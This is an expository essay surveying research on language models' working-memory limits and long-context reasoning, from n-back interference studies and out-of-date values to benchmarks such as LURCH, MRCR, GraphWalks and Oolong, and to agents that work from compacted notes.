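The n-back results are the most puzzling because the task is so simple. In a 2-back test, the model compares each letter with the one two places back, which is always in view. Yet *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) reports that several earlier studies found that models, like people, get worse as *n* grows. Gong, Wan and Wang reported this for ChatGPT in 2024. In 2025, Hu and Lewis found that weaker models sometimes drift into an easier task, such as comparing each letter with the one just before it.

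Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each sequence had 24 letters, and the prompt included three solved examples. It also showed the correct answers for all earlier letters, so that one mistake could not cause another.

Most letters are not matches, so accuracy would mislead here, as it does for a rare disease. Gong used a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which compares hits, the matches a model correctly reports, with false alarms, the non-matches it wrongly reports as matches:

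d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into about 1 and 16 per cent into about −1. A model with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2, and one that answers at random has a d′ of 0.

The median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Only a few small models drifted into an easier task, and only from 4-back upwards, so drift cannot explain the decline. Most mistakes involved lures, which are letters that match something nearby but not at the right distance. In a 2-back test on the sequence R, T, K, R, the last R is a lure because it matches the letter three places back. It should be compared with T, so the correct answer is "no match". At 2-back, the models wrongly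 reported a match for 79 per cent of lures one place off, against 4 per cent of other non-matches.

A model might make mistakes on lures for two reasons. It might fail to find the right letter because its attention spreads to neighbouring positions, or it might find the right letter but decide wrongly because information from other letters gets mixed in. Both explanations predict these mistakes, so counting them cannot show which is right, and Gong looked inside the models instead.

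Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, and each head computes its own attention weights. To find the heads that matter for this task, Gong ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the letter *n* places back, so that the correct answer changed. He then copied the output of one head from the first run into the second. If this alone shifted the second run's answer towards the first run's, the head was important.

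He then checked where the most important attention heads were attending when a model missed a true match. Across most of the models, the heads attended to a neighbouring position in only 16 per cent of misses at 2-back, and in even fewer at 3-back and 4-back. In the other misses, they attended to the right letter and the error occurred afterwards.

These figures are medians, and the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, does not fit them. Its important heads were attending elsewhere in 68 per cent of misses at 2-back and 51 per cent at 3-back. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the few that Gong followed may be a poorer guide to what the whole model had found. The evidence from attention is therefore weakest for the model closest to those people use.

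When a model mistook a lure for a match, its attention heads nearly always attended to the lure. This would be expected of heads that attend to earlier copies of the current letter, because the lure is such a copy. To answer correctly, the model must also use the distance between the two letters. Gong trained a simple classifier to tell matches from lures using only the numbers inside the model. At 2-back, the classifier's median AUC rounded to 1.00, while the model's own answers gave an AUC of 0.63. The model therefore contained the information needed to avoid the mistake, but that information had little effect on its answer.

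A classifier can find information that a model doesn't use in its decision, so Gong also changed the models and measured the effect. He sharpened the attention of the three most important heads by making large weights larger and small ones smaller, which raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Then, without changing attention, he removed half of the information about which letter stood at each competing position. This raised d′ by a median of 0.60, with increases in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *n*. Removing the same amount of random information had almost no effect.

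In a typical case at 2-back or 3-back, false alarms fell from 23 to 9 per cent, while hits stayed at a little over 80 per cent. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.6 before and 2.3 after. Qwen2.5 14B improved especially sharply, with its d′ at 3-back rising from 1.60 to 3.38. That is higher than its unaided score at 2-back, and it partly offsets the doubt about where this model's heads were attending.

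Gong explains the difference between the two changes with a simple model of the decision. Suppose that *s* is the gap that the correct letter creates between matches and non-matches, and *b* is the shift caused by competing letters, which is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches. The competing letters also add variance *v*, and everything else adds variance *u*. Then

d′ = (*s* + *b*) / √(*v* + *u*)

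Removing half of the competing information halves *b* and divides *v* by four. With invented values of *s* = 3, *b* = −1, *v* = 1 and *u* = 1, this raises d′ from 1.41 to 2.24. Sharpening one head removes only what leaks in through that head, but many heads in many layers leak. The formula does not explain why removing all of the competing information helped less than removing half.

This change isn't a practical fix, because the experimenter has to know the correct letter in advance. It does show that these models often have the item but fail to use it, like the radiologists with the gorilla.

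The failures also seem to come from what the models have learned rather than from a fixed limit of their design. Gong trained very small models on the n-back task alone. Those with one layer got worse as *n* grew, but most two-layer models did not, and their d′ was between 4.5 and 7.8 at every *n*. The language models in the study had at least six layers, so they were evidently deep enough for the task, but they had not learned to do it reliably from general training on text.

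### Values that are out of date

The letters in an n-back test are artificial, but the same kind of interference appears in records that change over time. A nurse might log blood pressure 120, pulse 80, blood pressure 128, pulse 76, blood pressure 125. The current values are 125 and 76. A reader who answers 128 for blood pressure has picked a value that was once correct. Psychologists call this proactive interference, when older information gets in the way of newer information.

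*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) used much longer logs of this kind, made of words. Each log had 46 headings, such as "visual art" or "tools", with between 3 and 400 successive values under each. The model had to give the last value for every heading. Wang and Sun tested a wide range of models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and finished testing in May 2025.

Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Large models remained fairly accurate even at 400 updates, but nearly all the medium-sized ones started with perfect scores and ended at zero. At first, the wrong answers were values that came just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from further back, and eventually models gave values that had never been in the log.

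A longer log is also harder to search, so Wang and Sun ran another version that kept the log the same length and varied only the number of headings in the question. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two headings, but right less than 5 per cent of the time when it had to report all 46. Across 30 open models, larger models tended to resist interference better. The length of the context window did not predict resistance, which suggests that a model with a larger window would not keep better track of what has changed.

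Telling the models to forget the old values hardly helped. With 100 updates, the instruction improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and many of the remaining mistakes were values from just before the instruction. Models could also state correctly that the answer was at the end of the log and still give the wrong value. Inserting a made-up question and answer partway through worked better, because it made the earlier updates look like a finished task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well on 150 updates as it normally did on 30 to 45. But the insertion makes the model give less weight to everything before it, so it doesn't help when some of the older values still matter.

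Wang and Sun contrast this with people, whose recall levels off in psychology experiments instead of falling to zero. This comparison makes people look better than they are, because the log had 18,400 entries at its longest and nobody could keep 46 changing values in mind without notes. A fairer comparison is with a clerk who crosses out each old value and writes in the new one, or with a few lines of ordinary software, since either would get every answer right.

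### How many instructions a model can follow

Instructions can also compete with one another. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured how many instructions a model can apply at once, using rules simple enough that none was harder than another. A rule might be to replace "lake" with "stone" wherever it appears in a meaningless string of words. A program checked all 642,430 replacements.

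The study tested only GPT-4o mini, which could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95 per cent of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number of rules fell to 18 or 19. GPT-4o mini is a small and rather old model, so these figures matter less than the method, which others can repeat on newer models.

If a model follows each of 80 rules 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it follows all 80 in less than 2 per cent of its answers (0.95 to the power 80 is about 0.017). Kutomanov reports that Eliav found much the same in practice, with all five models breaking at least one of 80 rules in practically every answer. Kutomanov also cites a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best model included 68 per cent of them. This result is harder to interpret,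 because fitting hundreds of words into a sensible report is difficult however well one remembers them.

### Letting the model take notes

Many of these tests make the model answer at once, which is a little like making a person do sums in their head. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving 18 models the same problems with and without room to write before answering. In one problem, Leo and Carol start with 15 points each. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2 and then 3, which leaves him with 12. The main problems had three, five or seven such changes.

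When the models had to reply with only the final number, they were right 31.7 per cent of the time, although they got 84.9 per cent of single sums right. When told to work step by step and given enough room to do so, they got 88.0 per cent right, and 12 of the 18 models solved all 60 problems. Each written step puts the running total into the context, so the model no longer has to work out the whole sequence at once.

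The low score without notes is partly due to the test's 16-token limit on replies. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14 of the 60 problems with the original instructions, but 52 when the instructions told it more firmly to give just the number. On a set of longer problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hit the limit every time and scored zero, so that score doesn't measure how well it can keep track of points.

GPT-5.2 had no such trouble on the main problems, solving 56 of 60 with its reasoning switched off and all 60 with written steps. But it solved only 21 of the 140 longer problems, which had 10 to 100 changes. From 50 changes upwards, no model got more than two out of 20 right. The weakness therefore persisted in a much stronger model than those that de Langis and colleagues and Gong had tested, at least when it could not write anything down. Hou and colleagues did not repeat the longer problems with written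 steps. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and we cannot tell from these scores how they would do.

Letting models write out their reasoning has not helped on every test. Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that reason in writing, and only the weakest of the four improved. Above about 100 updates, the reasoning versions ran out of space before they reached an answer. In the points problems, a model needs to write only one short line per change. To track the 46-heading log the same way, it would have to write thousands of lines and then find the latest entry for each heading among them, which is the task it already had trouble with.

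## Reasoning over very long inputs

People mostly give language models ordinary documents, such as contracts, medical files or a year of email, which rarely require a reader to keep 46 changing values apart. Context windows are now large enough to hold these documents in full. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a million-token window for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month. If Bostrom is right, a model with a whole archive in its context window should reason about it at least as well as about a single page.

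Early evidence suggested that models used long inputs poorly. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models did worse when the information they needed was in the middle of a long input, as Qin, Barker and colleagues recount in *Beyond Context Length* (2026). A year later, the RULER benchmark showed that most models could effectively use at most about half the context window their developers claimed. Researchers usually blamed poor retrieval. If that is the cause, a model that finds every relevant fact should do as well on a long input as on a short one.

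### Right facts, wrong answer

Du, Tian and colleagues tested this prediction in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They took short problems that models can often solve and split each into evidence and a question. In the simplest task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three. The other tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programming exercises. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the evidence and the question. To make retrieval as easy as they could, they kept the evidence in one piece at the very beginning.

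In a separate run, two small open models had to repeat the evidence and the question exactly, and any difference counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens in the input, Llama 3.1 8B did this on 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, about as many as without the essays. Yet its accuracy in answering those problems fell by 24.2 per cent. On the sums, its accuracy dropped from 96 per cent to below 40 per cent within the first 7,000 tokens, while its recall hardly changed.

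The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. With 30,000 spaces, both models still lost at least seven percentage points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on the sums. In one example, the problem stated that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. The model answered 146 when the question came directly after the problem. When 25,000 spaces separated them, it wrote that x2 was 100, then said in the next step that it did not have the value of x2.

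Blank space still takes up some of a model's attention, so the researchers ran a stricter test in which they masked the filler, preventing the model from attending to it. The model then worked from the same words as in the short version, but with position numbers that put the evidence up to 30,000 tokens away from the question.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no gap | Llama, gap of 30,000 | Mistral 7B, no gap | Mistral, gap of 30,000 |
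|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The distance between the evidence and the question must have contributed to the loss, because the masked filler couldn't compete with the evidence for attention. Du and colleagues connect the loss to a bias towards certain positions that models pick up in training. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. In another test, they put the blank space before both the evidence and the question, so the two were as close together as in the short version, and accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

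The evidence is much weaker for the three commercial models, which took only the blank-space test. GPT-4o lost seven points in mathematics, one in multiple choice and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained six points in mathematics. A Claude Sonnet model fell from 82 to 15 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, but guessing among four options would have given 25 per cent, so it was probably failing to give a usable answer. The researchers did not check whether the commercial models could repeat the evidence, partly because these models sometimes refused to. The finding that reasoning fails although recall holds therefore rests on two small models. All five models date from about 2024.

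Du and colleagues also found a simple remedy, which was to ask the model to recite the relevant evidence and then give it a fresh prompt containing only the recited text and the question. With 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy in mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent, close to the 70.6 per cent it scored without filler. GPT-4o, which had less to regain, improved by at most four points on two sets of questions from RULER. Mistral's recovery is good evidence that it could reason with the facts all along and that the long input was impairing its reasoning. But the remedy requires a model to identify the facts it will need before it starts reasoning.

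### Looking something up halfway through

A reader often has to work on a problem before knowing what to look up. A doctor, for example, may have to calculate a patient's kidney function before knowing which row of a dosing table applies. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) created an artificial version of this situation by giving a model a long list of keys, each with a value. In one version the prompt named the key to look up, and in the other the model had to solve a mathematics problem whose answer was the key.

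Whitecross and Rahimi tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on lists of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. All five retrieved values much less accurately after solving a problem, although they usually solved it correctly. The researchers call this being "lost in thought".

To find out what had gone wrong, they interrupted the models in the middle of an answer and supplied the correct key and the exact words leading up to the value. The models only had to copy the value from the list, but they still often made one up. The problem was therefore mainly in copying, much as Gong's models often attended to the right letter in the n-back test and then gave the wrong answer. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the model's own reasoning interferes, because it fills the context with text that resembles what the model is looking for. Writing out the steps had helped models keep score in the points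 problems, where each step replaced the one before. In the look-up task, the notes interfered because the model needed to copy something that came before them.

Whitecross and Rahimi then trained two of the models to insert a marker whenever they needed something from the context. Until the model wrote a closing marker, software let it write only sequences of words that appeared in the context. On long inputs, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 7.5 to 86.3 per cent on problems that required reasoning and then a look-up. The training texts had at most 10,000 tokens, but the benefit extended to inputs of 128,000.

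Accurate copying helped much less on tasks that require combining many facts. On questions about long documents, Qwen's score rose only from 33.2 to 35.5, and the Llama model became worse at summarising. These are small models, and larger ones may not lose track of information as easily while reasoning.

### Where the evidence lies

Adding filler to a text isolates the effect of length, but real documents differ in other ways too. One question about a 300-page report may depend on a single paragraph, and another on remarks in ten different chapters. Qin and colleagues tried to measure such differences with LURCH, a benchmark of 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The median text has 103,000 tokens, about as long as a novel.

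Their first measure, evidence scope, is the share of the text that a reader needs to answer the question. The second, evidence dispersion, is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and the last piece of evidence:

scope = *S* / *L*

dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

Here *L* is the length of the text, *S* is the total length of the evidence, and *H* is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last.

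Suppose a text has 100,000 tokens and the evidence is three passages of 200 tokens each, starting at positions 10,000, 50,000 and 90,000. Then *S* is 600, and the scope is 600/100,000, or 0.6 per cent. The stretch runs from position 10,000 to 90,199, so *H* is 80,200. The dispersion is (80,200 − 600)/(100,000 − 600), or about 0.80. If the passages started at 10,000, 10,300 and 10,600, the scope would be the same, but the dispersion would be only 0.002. The dispersion measure is fairly crude, since moving the middle passage anywhere between the other two does not change it.

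The third measure, reasoning depth, is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the one before. Reading an answer straight from the text has a depth of one. Finding out which of two films came out first has a depth of two, because the reader looks up both years and then compares them. The two look-ups count as one level because neither depends on the other, so finding the earliest of ten films could also have a depth of two. Reasoning depth differs from what Halford tested, which was how many variables a person can relate at once.

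Most questions in LURCH need very little of the text, with a median scope of 0.66 per cent. Sixty-five per cent of the questions have a depth of two or more. Qin and colleagues gave the full texts to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models, Qwen3.8 27B and Qwen3.5 4B, and asked each question three times. They then estimated how the score changes with each property, holding the others constant. In the table, "low" and "high" are the 25th and 75th percentiles among questions from the same source.

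| Property | Change in score from low to high (points) | Cost of a longer text when the property is low | Cost of a longer text when it is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.66 | | |
| Scope | −2.14 | −0.75 | −1.64 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.13 | −2.01 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −1.16 | −1.82 |

These effects are modest. Performance falls with length by an estimated two points when the evidence is dispersed and one point when it is close together, although the paper's summary describes performance in the dispersed case as one that "degrades sharply". The difference is statistically reliable for scope and dispersion, but not for depth. The effects also vary between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, scored slightly higher on questions with a larger scope.

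Scores fall further when a question combines several difficulties. The models scored 5.4 points below average on the 164 questions that were above the median for their source on all three properties but not extreme on any. This is roughly the sum expected from the separate effects.

LURCH may understate the problem. Its shortest texts already have 32,000 tokens, more than Du and colleagues needed to halve Llama's score on the sums, so it has no single-page results to compare with those for long texts. Where a source did not mark the evidence, Qin and colleagues kept a question only if a model answered it correctly three times out of three from the evidence alone, which removes many questions that need difficult reasoning. The two models that estimated depth gave the same number for only 66 per cent of the questions, and errors in such estimates usually make a relationship look weaker than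 it is. But the results are correlations, and the questions with scattered evidence may be harder in some way that nobody measured.

### Searching a long list

Recent models fail worst at a task that a few lines of code could do perfectly. In Jain and Velingker's *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (2026), the model receives a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters (128,000 tokens) and has to find five neighbouring strings that are in alphabetical order. A harder version adds eight decoys, which are groups of five strings that would be in order if two in the middle were swapped.

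| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five words, no decoys | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Eight decoys scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Eight decoys close to the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| No decoys, but find the longest run in order | 23% | 12% | 2% |

All three models used their high reasoning setting. Scattered decoys reduced their scores to almost nothing, but the same number of decoys did no harm when they were close to the answer. Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster of nearly sorted words forms a distinctive region, which the model can find quickly and then examine in detail. This fits with LURCH, where longer inputs did more harm when the evidence was dispersed, although the drop here is far larger.

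It is not clear why adding eight decoys caused such a large drop, since a random list of 26,000 words should already contain, by chance, over 400 groups of five with the same flaw. The decoys lowered scores much less in lists of words taken from real documents, where Opus 4.6 fell from 61 to 49 per cent and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36 per cent.

When the models were wrong, they never got the first word of the sequence right, so they had failed to find it rather than miscopied it. Most often they ran out of tokens. Jain and Velingker let them write at most 16,000, an eighth of the length of the list, so no model could copy out the whole list and check it word by word. When there were no decoys, raising the limit to 128,000 tokens increased the share of lists in which GPT-5.4 found the sequence from 62 to 92 per cent. It still did worse with decoys at every limit. Opus 4.6, tested on only five lists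 with a limit of 64,000 tokens, sometimes ran out again and sometimes wrote over 50,000 tokens and then declined to answer.

Commercial developers do not show a model's full reasoning, so Jain and Velingker read what the open models had written. Some reached the right place in the list, expressed uncertainty and then repeated the same line over and over. Others copied out long sections of the list. A person with a pencil would go through the list once, comparing each word with the next, and would need to remember only how many words in a row had been in order. The models had better access to the list than any person could, but they did not stick to such a method.

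The number of items also mattered more than the number of tokens. When the researchers used shorter words, so that 60,000 of them fitted into the same 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92 to 10 per cent. A context window's size in tokens is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can search through.

### How far the problem has shrunk

Developers mostly report a retrieval test called MRCR. The model reads a very long conversation in which a user asks for many essays, poems and other short texts. In the hardest version, eight of the replies answer the same request, and the model must reproduce a particular one, such as the third poem about a given subject.

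In late 2025, models did badly on this test when inputs were close to a million tokens. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 77 per cent at 128,000 tokens but 26.3 per cent at a million, according to R&D World. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that, at a million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 76 per cent. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent on inputs of 512,000 to a million. The company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 91.5 and 73.8 per cent on the same ranges.

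Progress has not been steady. According to AllThings.How, the score at a million tokens fell from 78.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32.2 per cent for its successor, Opus 4.7, although the newer model was better at programming. The figures also come from the developers. OpenAI reports the best score from any reasoning setting, and its table leaves the MRCR results for Claude and Gemini models blank.

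A high score on MRCR, a retrieval test, doesn't show whether a model reasons well over a long input. Du and colleagues found small models that could recite every fact and still failed to use them. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting difficulties with language models, and he is probably right about retrieval.

GraphWalks comes closer to testing reasoning. The model reads a long list of connections between points in a network, named only by meaningless codes. In one type of question, it must find the points that lead directly to a given point. In another, it must start from a point and follow the connections outwards for several steps, using each result to find the next. *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 97.7 per cent on the first type and 80.0 per cent on the second, with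 inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens. The inputs were equally long for both types, so the lower score probably reflects the extra steps.

Scores on this test have risen quickly too. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 45.4 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 41.2, though R&D World warns that these two scores cover different ranges of input length from the Mythos figure. By November, Google claimed 95.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon on inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. That score may combine easy and hard questions.

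GPT-6 Astra scores lower on at least one other test, with 81 per cent for long-context reasoning according to Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page on a site that offers access to many models. This test and MRCR use different questions, so the gap between 81 and 96.3 per cent doesn't measure how much reasoning adds to the difficulty. Measuring that would require giving the newest models the same problems with and without the surrounding text, as Du and colleagues did with older ones. For now, the evidence indicates that the best models retrieve information almost perfectly from a million tokens, and that reasoning over long inputs has improved greatly but unevenly.

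### What a person could read in the time

A model that does worse on a very long input than on a single page can still do far better than a person with a deadline. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a million tokens, which is more than a working week. OpenAI charges $10 for Astra to read that much. No human reader could then reproduce the third of eight similar poems from memory, which Astra does almost every time.

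The median text in LURCH would take a person about five hours to read, so someone with one hour could read a fifth of it. If an answer depended on three passages at random places in the text, the chance that all three fell within that fifth would be 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). An index or a word search improves the odds, but only for someone who knows what to look for. Questions whose evidence is scattered through a text are slightly harder for the models in LURCH, but close to impossible for a person who can't finish reading it.

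Given enough time, a person can do better than a model. At one word a second, checking Jain and Velingker's list of 26,000 words would take a person about seven hours. The work would be tedious, but a careful person would probably find the five words in order, and eight scattered decoys would add only a few seconds.

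## Working from short notes instead of the full record

A language model can read a little at a time and write down what it will need later, as a person does when checking a long list with a pencil. If models are effective because they have a large context, working this way should make them worse.

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested working from short notes on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The main motive was to reduce cost. On three open models, producing a token with a 256,000-token context window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as with a 16,000-token window.

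### One task, three ways of remembering it

An agent is a language model that works by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. To repair a program that prints the wrong date, an agent might search the code for the function that formats dates, open the file, run the tests, change a line and run the tests again. Belcak and colleagues compared three ways of handling the record of such work.

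With full history, every command and result stays in the context until the task ends. By the last test run, the context contains the search results, the file, both test reports and all the agent's mistakes.

The second way is compaction, which replaces a long record of work with a short summary that the model continues from. In one setup, the agent works until its context reaches 18,000 tokens. The software then prompts it to write a recap of the goal, the facts it has established, the changes it has made, the approaches that failed and the steps that remain. The limit is 24,000 tokens, which leaves room for the recap. A new conversation then starts with only the original task and the recap.

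In the third way, the agent can take only one action per context. It reads the task and its notes, issues a single command, reads the result and updates the notes. The software then discards everything else. When the agent is ready to change the faulty line, it has only its notes about the file it opened earlier, but it can open the file again.

### Results on long tasks

Belcak and colleagues compared compaction with full history on six sets of long tasks, using three or four settings for each set, for a total of 22 comparisons per model. With compaction, Opus 4.5's scores ranged from 3.7 points lower to 5.6 points higher, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 3.3 points lower to 4.4 points higher. Opus lost more than two points in only one comparison, and GPT in five.

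They tested one action per context on two of the sets. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from software projects, and hidden tests check each repair. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that the agent carries out by typing commands. The brackets show the largest context the agent needed, first for the median task and then for the most demanding one.

| Model and test | Full history | Best compaction setting | One action per context |
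|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% (32,000; 200,000) | 74.8% (19,000; 22,000) | 70.2% (8,000; 16,000) |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% (27,000; 130,000) | 52.8% (24,000; 31,000) | 51.8% (9,000; 19,000) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% (18,000; 173,000) | 88.8% (22,000; 35,000) | 82.4% (7,000; 15,000) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% (17,000; 133,000) | 88.8% (23,000; 40,000) | 84.3% (8,000; 37,000) |

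The gains from compaction are probably smaller than they look. The middle column shows the best of four settings, so it includes some luck, and the gain for Opus on Terminal-Bench is five tasks. GPT's best result on SWE-bench came from the loosest setting, where at least half of its tasks finished without any compaction.

The last column shows the stricter test, because it shortens the context on every task. Opus's score did not fall and GPT's fell by two to three points, although the median task used less than half as much context as with the full history. But even with the full history, the median task had needed at most 32,000 tokens, so most of these tasks never came near the limit of a modern context window.

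Compaction lowered both models' accuracy at every setting on FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. The losses ranged from 1.3 to 3.7 points. When an answer combines many facts, a summary written halfway through may leave out one that matters later.

Writing useful notes also takes skill. Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries worked poorly because they gave everything equal weight. The best notes kept the task nearly word for word and otherwise included only what the remaining work would need. Some smaller models could not work within such tight limits. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Qwen 3 Coder Next's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 53.0 to 3.6 per cent, mostly because the model wrote so much that it made little progress between recaps.

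### Reading only what the question needs

For long inputs, the researchers compared a model that received the whole text with one that could search the text in files, a method they call selective reading. In one recorded example, the agent had to find which industries other than broadcasting had the most consumer-related infringements over three decades, using four documents with about 404,000 characters in total. It searched for phrases such as "infringement notices", narrowed the search to one report and opened a 28-line passage with counts for several industries.

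Across seven sets of questions, selective reading changed Opus's accuracy by −0.4 to +40 points and GPT's by +1 to +31. The table shows four of these sets and gives a range where the researchers tried several compaction settings.

| Test | Opus 4.5, whole text | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole text | GPT-5.6 Sol, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (varied long documents) | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
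| LOONG (sets of reports, cases or papers) | 70.1% | 79.3–80.2% | 79.3% | 82.7–84.6% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0% | 80.0–84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| RULER (mostly retrieval) | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |

The shorter context doesn't explain all of this improvement. The RULER texts were 256,000 or 500,000 tokens long, and Opus 4.5's context window holds 200,000, so it can't have received the whole text at once. On LOONG, Opus also wrote over 3,000 tokens per question when it read selectively, compared with about 200 when it received the whole text. The extra writing may have helped, since writing out intermediate steps greatly improved models' scores on the simple points problems described earlier. On LongBench v2, Opus wrote about as much either way, and its accuracy hardly changed.

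*SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of short notes. Its agent searches a long document, records what it finds as short statements, each linked to its source passage, and then answers from those statements alone. When the agent had to answer from the full record of its search instead, accuracy fell from 78.2 to 70.5 per cent, although it could still search the document and used about as many tokens. The change also removed a step in which the agent checks its notes for gaps, so the short notes may not explain the whole difference.

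SCOUT assumes, as its developers acknowledge, that a question needs only a small part of the document. They have not tested it on documents where most of the content matters. The same limitation applies to Belcak and colleagues' long inputs, where the median number of compactions was zero or one. Their agents mostly found the right passage and answered, so the results show how well search works when a passage contains the answer.

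### What a summary has to lose

Belcak and colleagues give an example in which compaction must eventually fail. An agent tosses a coin repeatedly and later has to report the result of a particular toss. A thousand tosses can produce 2^1000 different sequences, so a complete record takes 1,000 bits. If the notes can hold only 500 bits, many different sequences will lead to the same notes, however well the agent writes them.

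Their answer is to store every message outside the context, where the agent can search for it. To report the 700th toss, the agent looks it up. This works well for questions about single tosses.

Other questions depend on every toss, so the agent can't answer them by searching for one entry. To tell whether there were more heads than tails, it can read the record in pieces and keep a count of heads, which takes only ten bits for a thousand tosses. To find the longest run of heads, it needs two numbers, the length of the current run and the length of the longest so far. Very short notes are enough in both cases, provided that the agent reads the whole record and notes the right things.

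### When every record counts

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such questions. A model might receive thousands of short texts and have to identify the most common category, or determine whether a given category became more common after a certain date. Classifying one text is easy, but most models scored below 50 per cent when the input was 128,000 tokens long. Supplying the correct category for every text raised four models' scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in finding and counting the relevant texts.

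Selective reading doesn't solve this. On questions about transcripts of a role-playing game, GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it used a search tool for up to five steps than when it read everything. The tool was basic, but a search that returns only a few passages can't give a reliable total.

A model can also do badly when the whole text fits in its context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, turned part of Oolong into questions whose answers are lists of pairs of entries. Scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses pairs or lists wrong ones. GPT-5 scored 0.1, although the texts had 32,000 tokens and easily fit in its window. The researchers then kept the text outside the context and let GPT-5 write programs that passed small pieces of it to other copies of a model and stored their answers. This raised the score to between 58 and 76, depending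 on how many levels of copies they allowed.

In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, published in July 2026, Song, Yin and colleagues replaced the reading with a tally. They studied questions such as how many different users reported an error, where a user who complains five times counts once. They point out that attention is badly suited to this because it averages. The average of 0 and 2 is 1, and so is the average of a single 1, so an average doesn't show how many records went into it.

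The tally uses an established method called HyperLogLog. A formula turns each user's name into a random-looking string of zeros and ones. About one name in 1,024 gives a string that begins with ten zeros, so the longest run of opening zeros roughly indicates how many different names have appeared. An estimate from a single run is unreliable, so the method divides the names into 2,048 groups and keeps the longest run for each. A repeated name always gives the same string, so it doesn't change the tally. The tally takes up two kilobytes however long the record is, and its typical error is 1.04/√2048, or about 2.3 per cent.

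Song and colleagues gave two open models either the number from the tally or the full record, and had them choose between two answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. With the tally, Qwen 3.6 got 92.0 per cent right and Gemma 4 got 99.4 per cent. With the full record, their best scores were 31.0 and 43.1 per cent. Nearly half of the records were too long for the models, and the researchers counted those questions as wrong. On the records that fitted, Qwen scored 96.8 per cent with the tally and at most 57.4 per cent with the full record.

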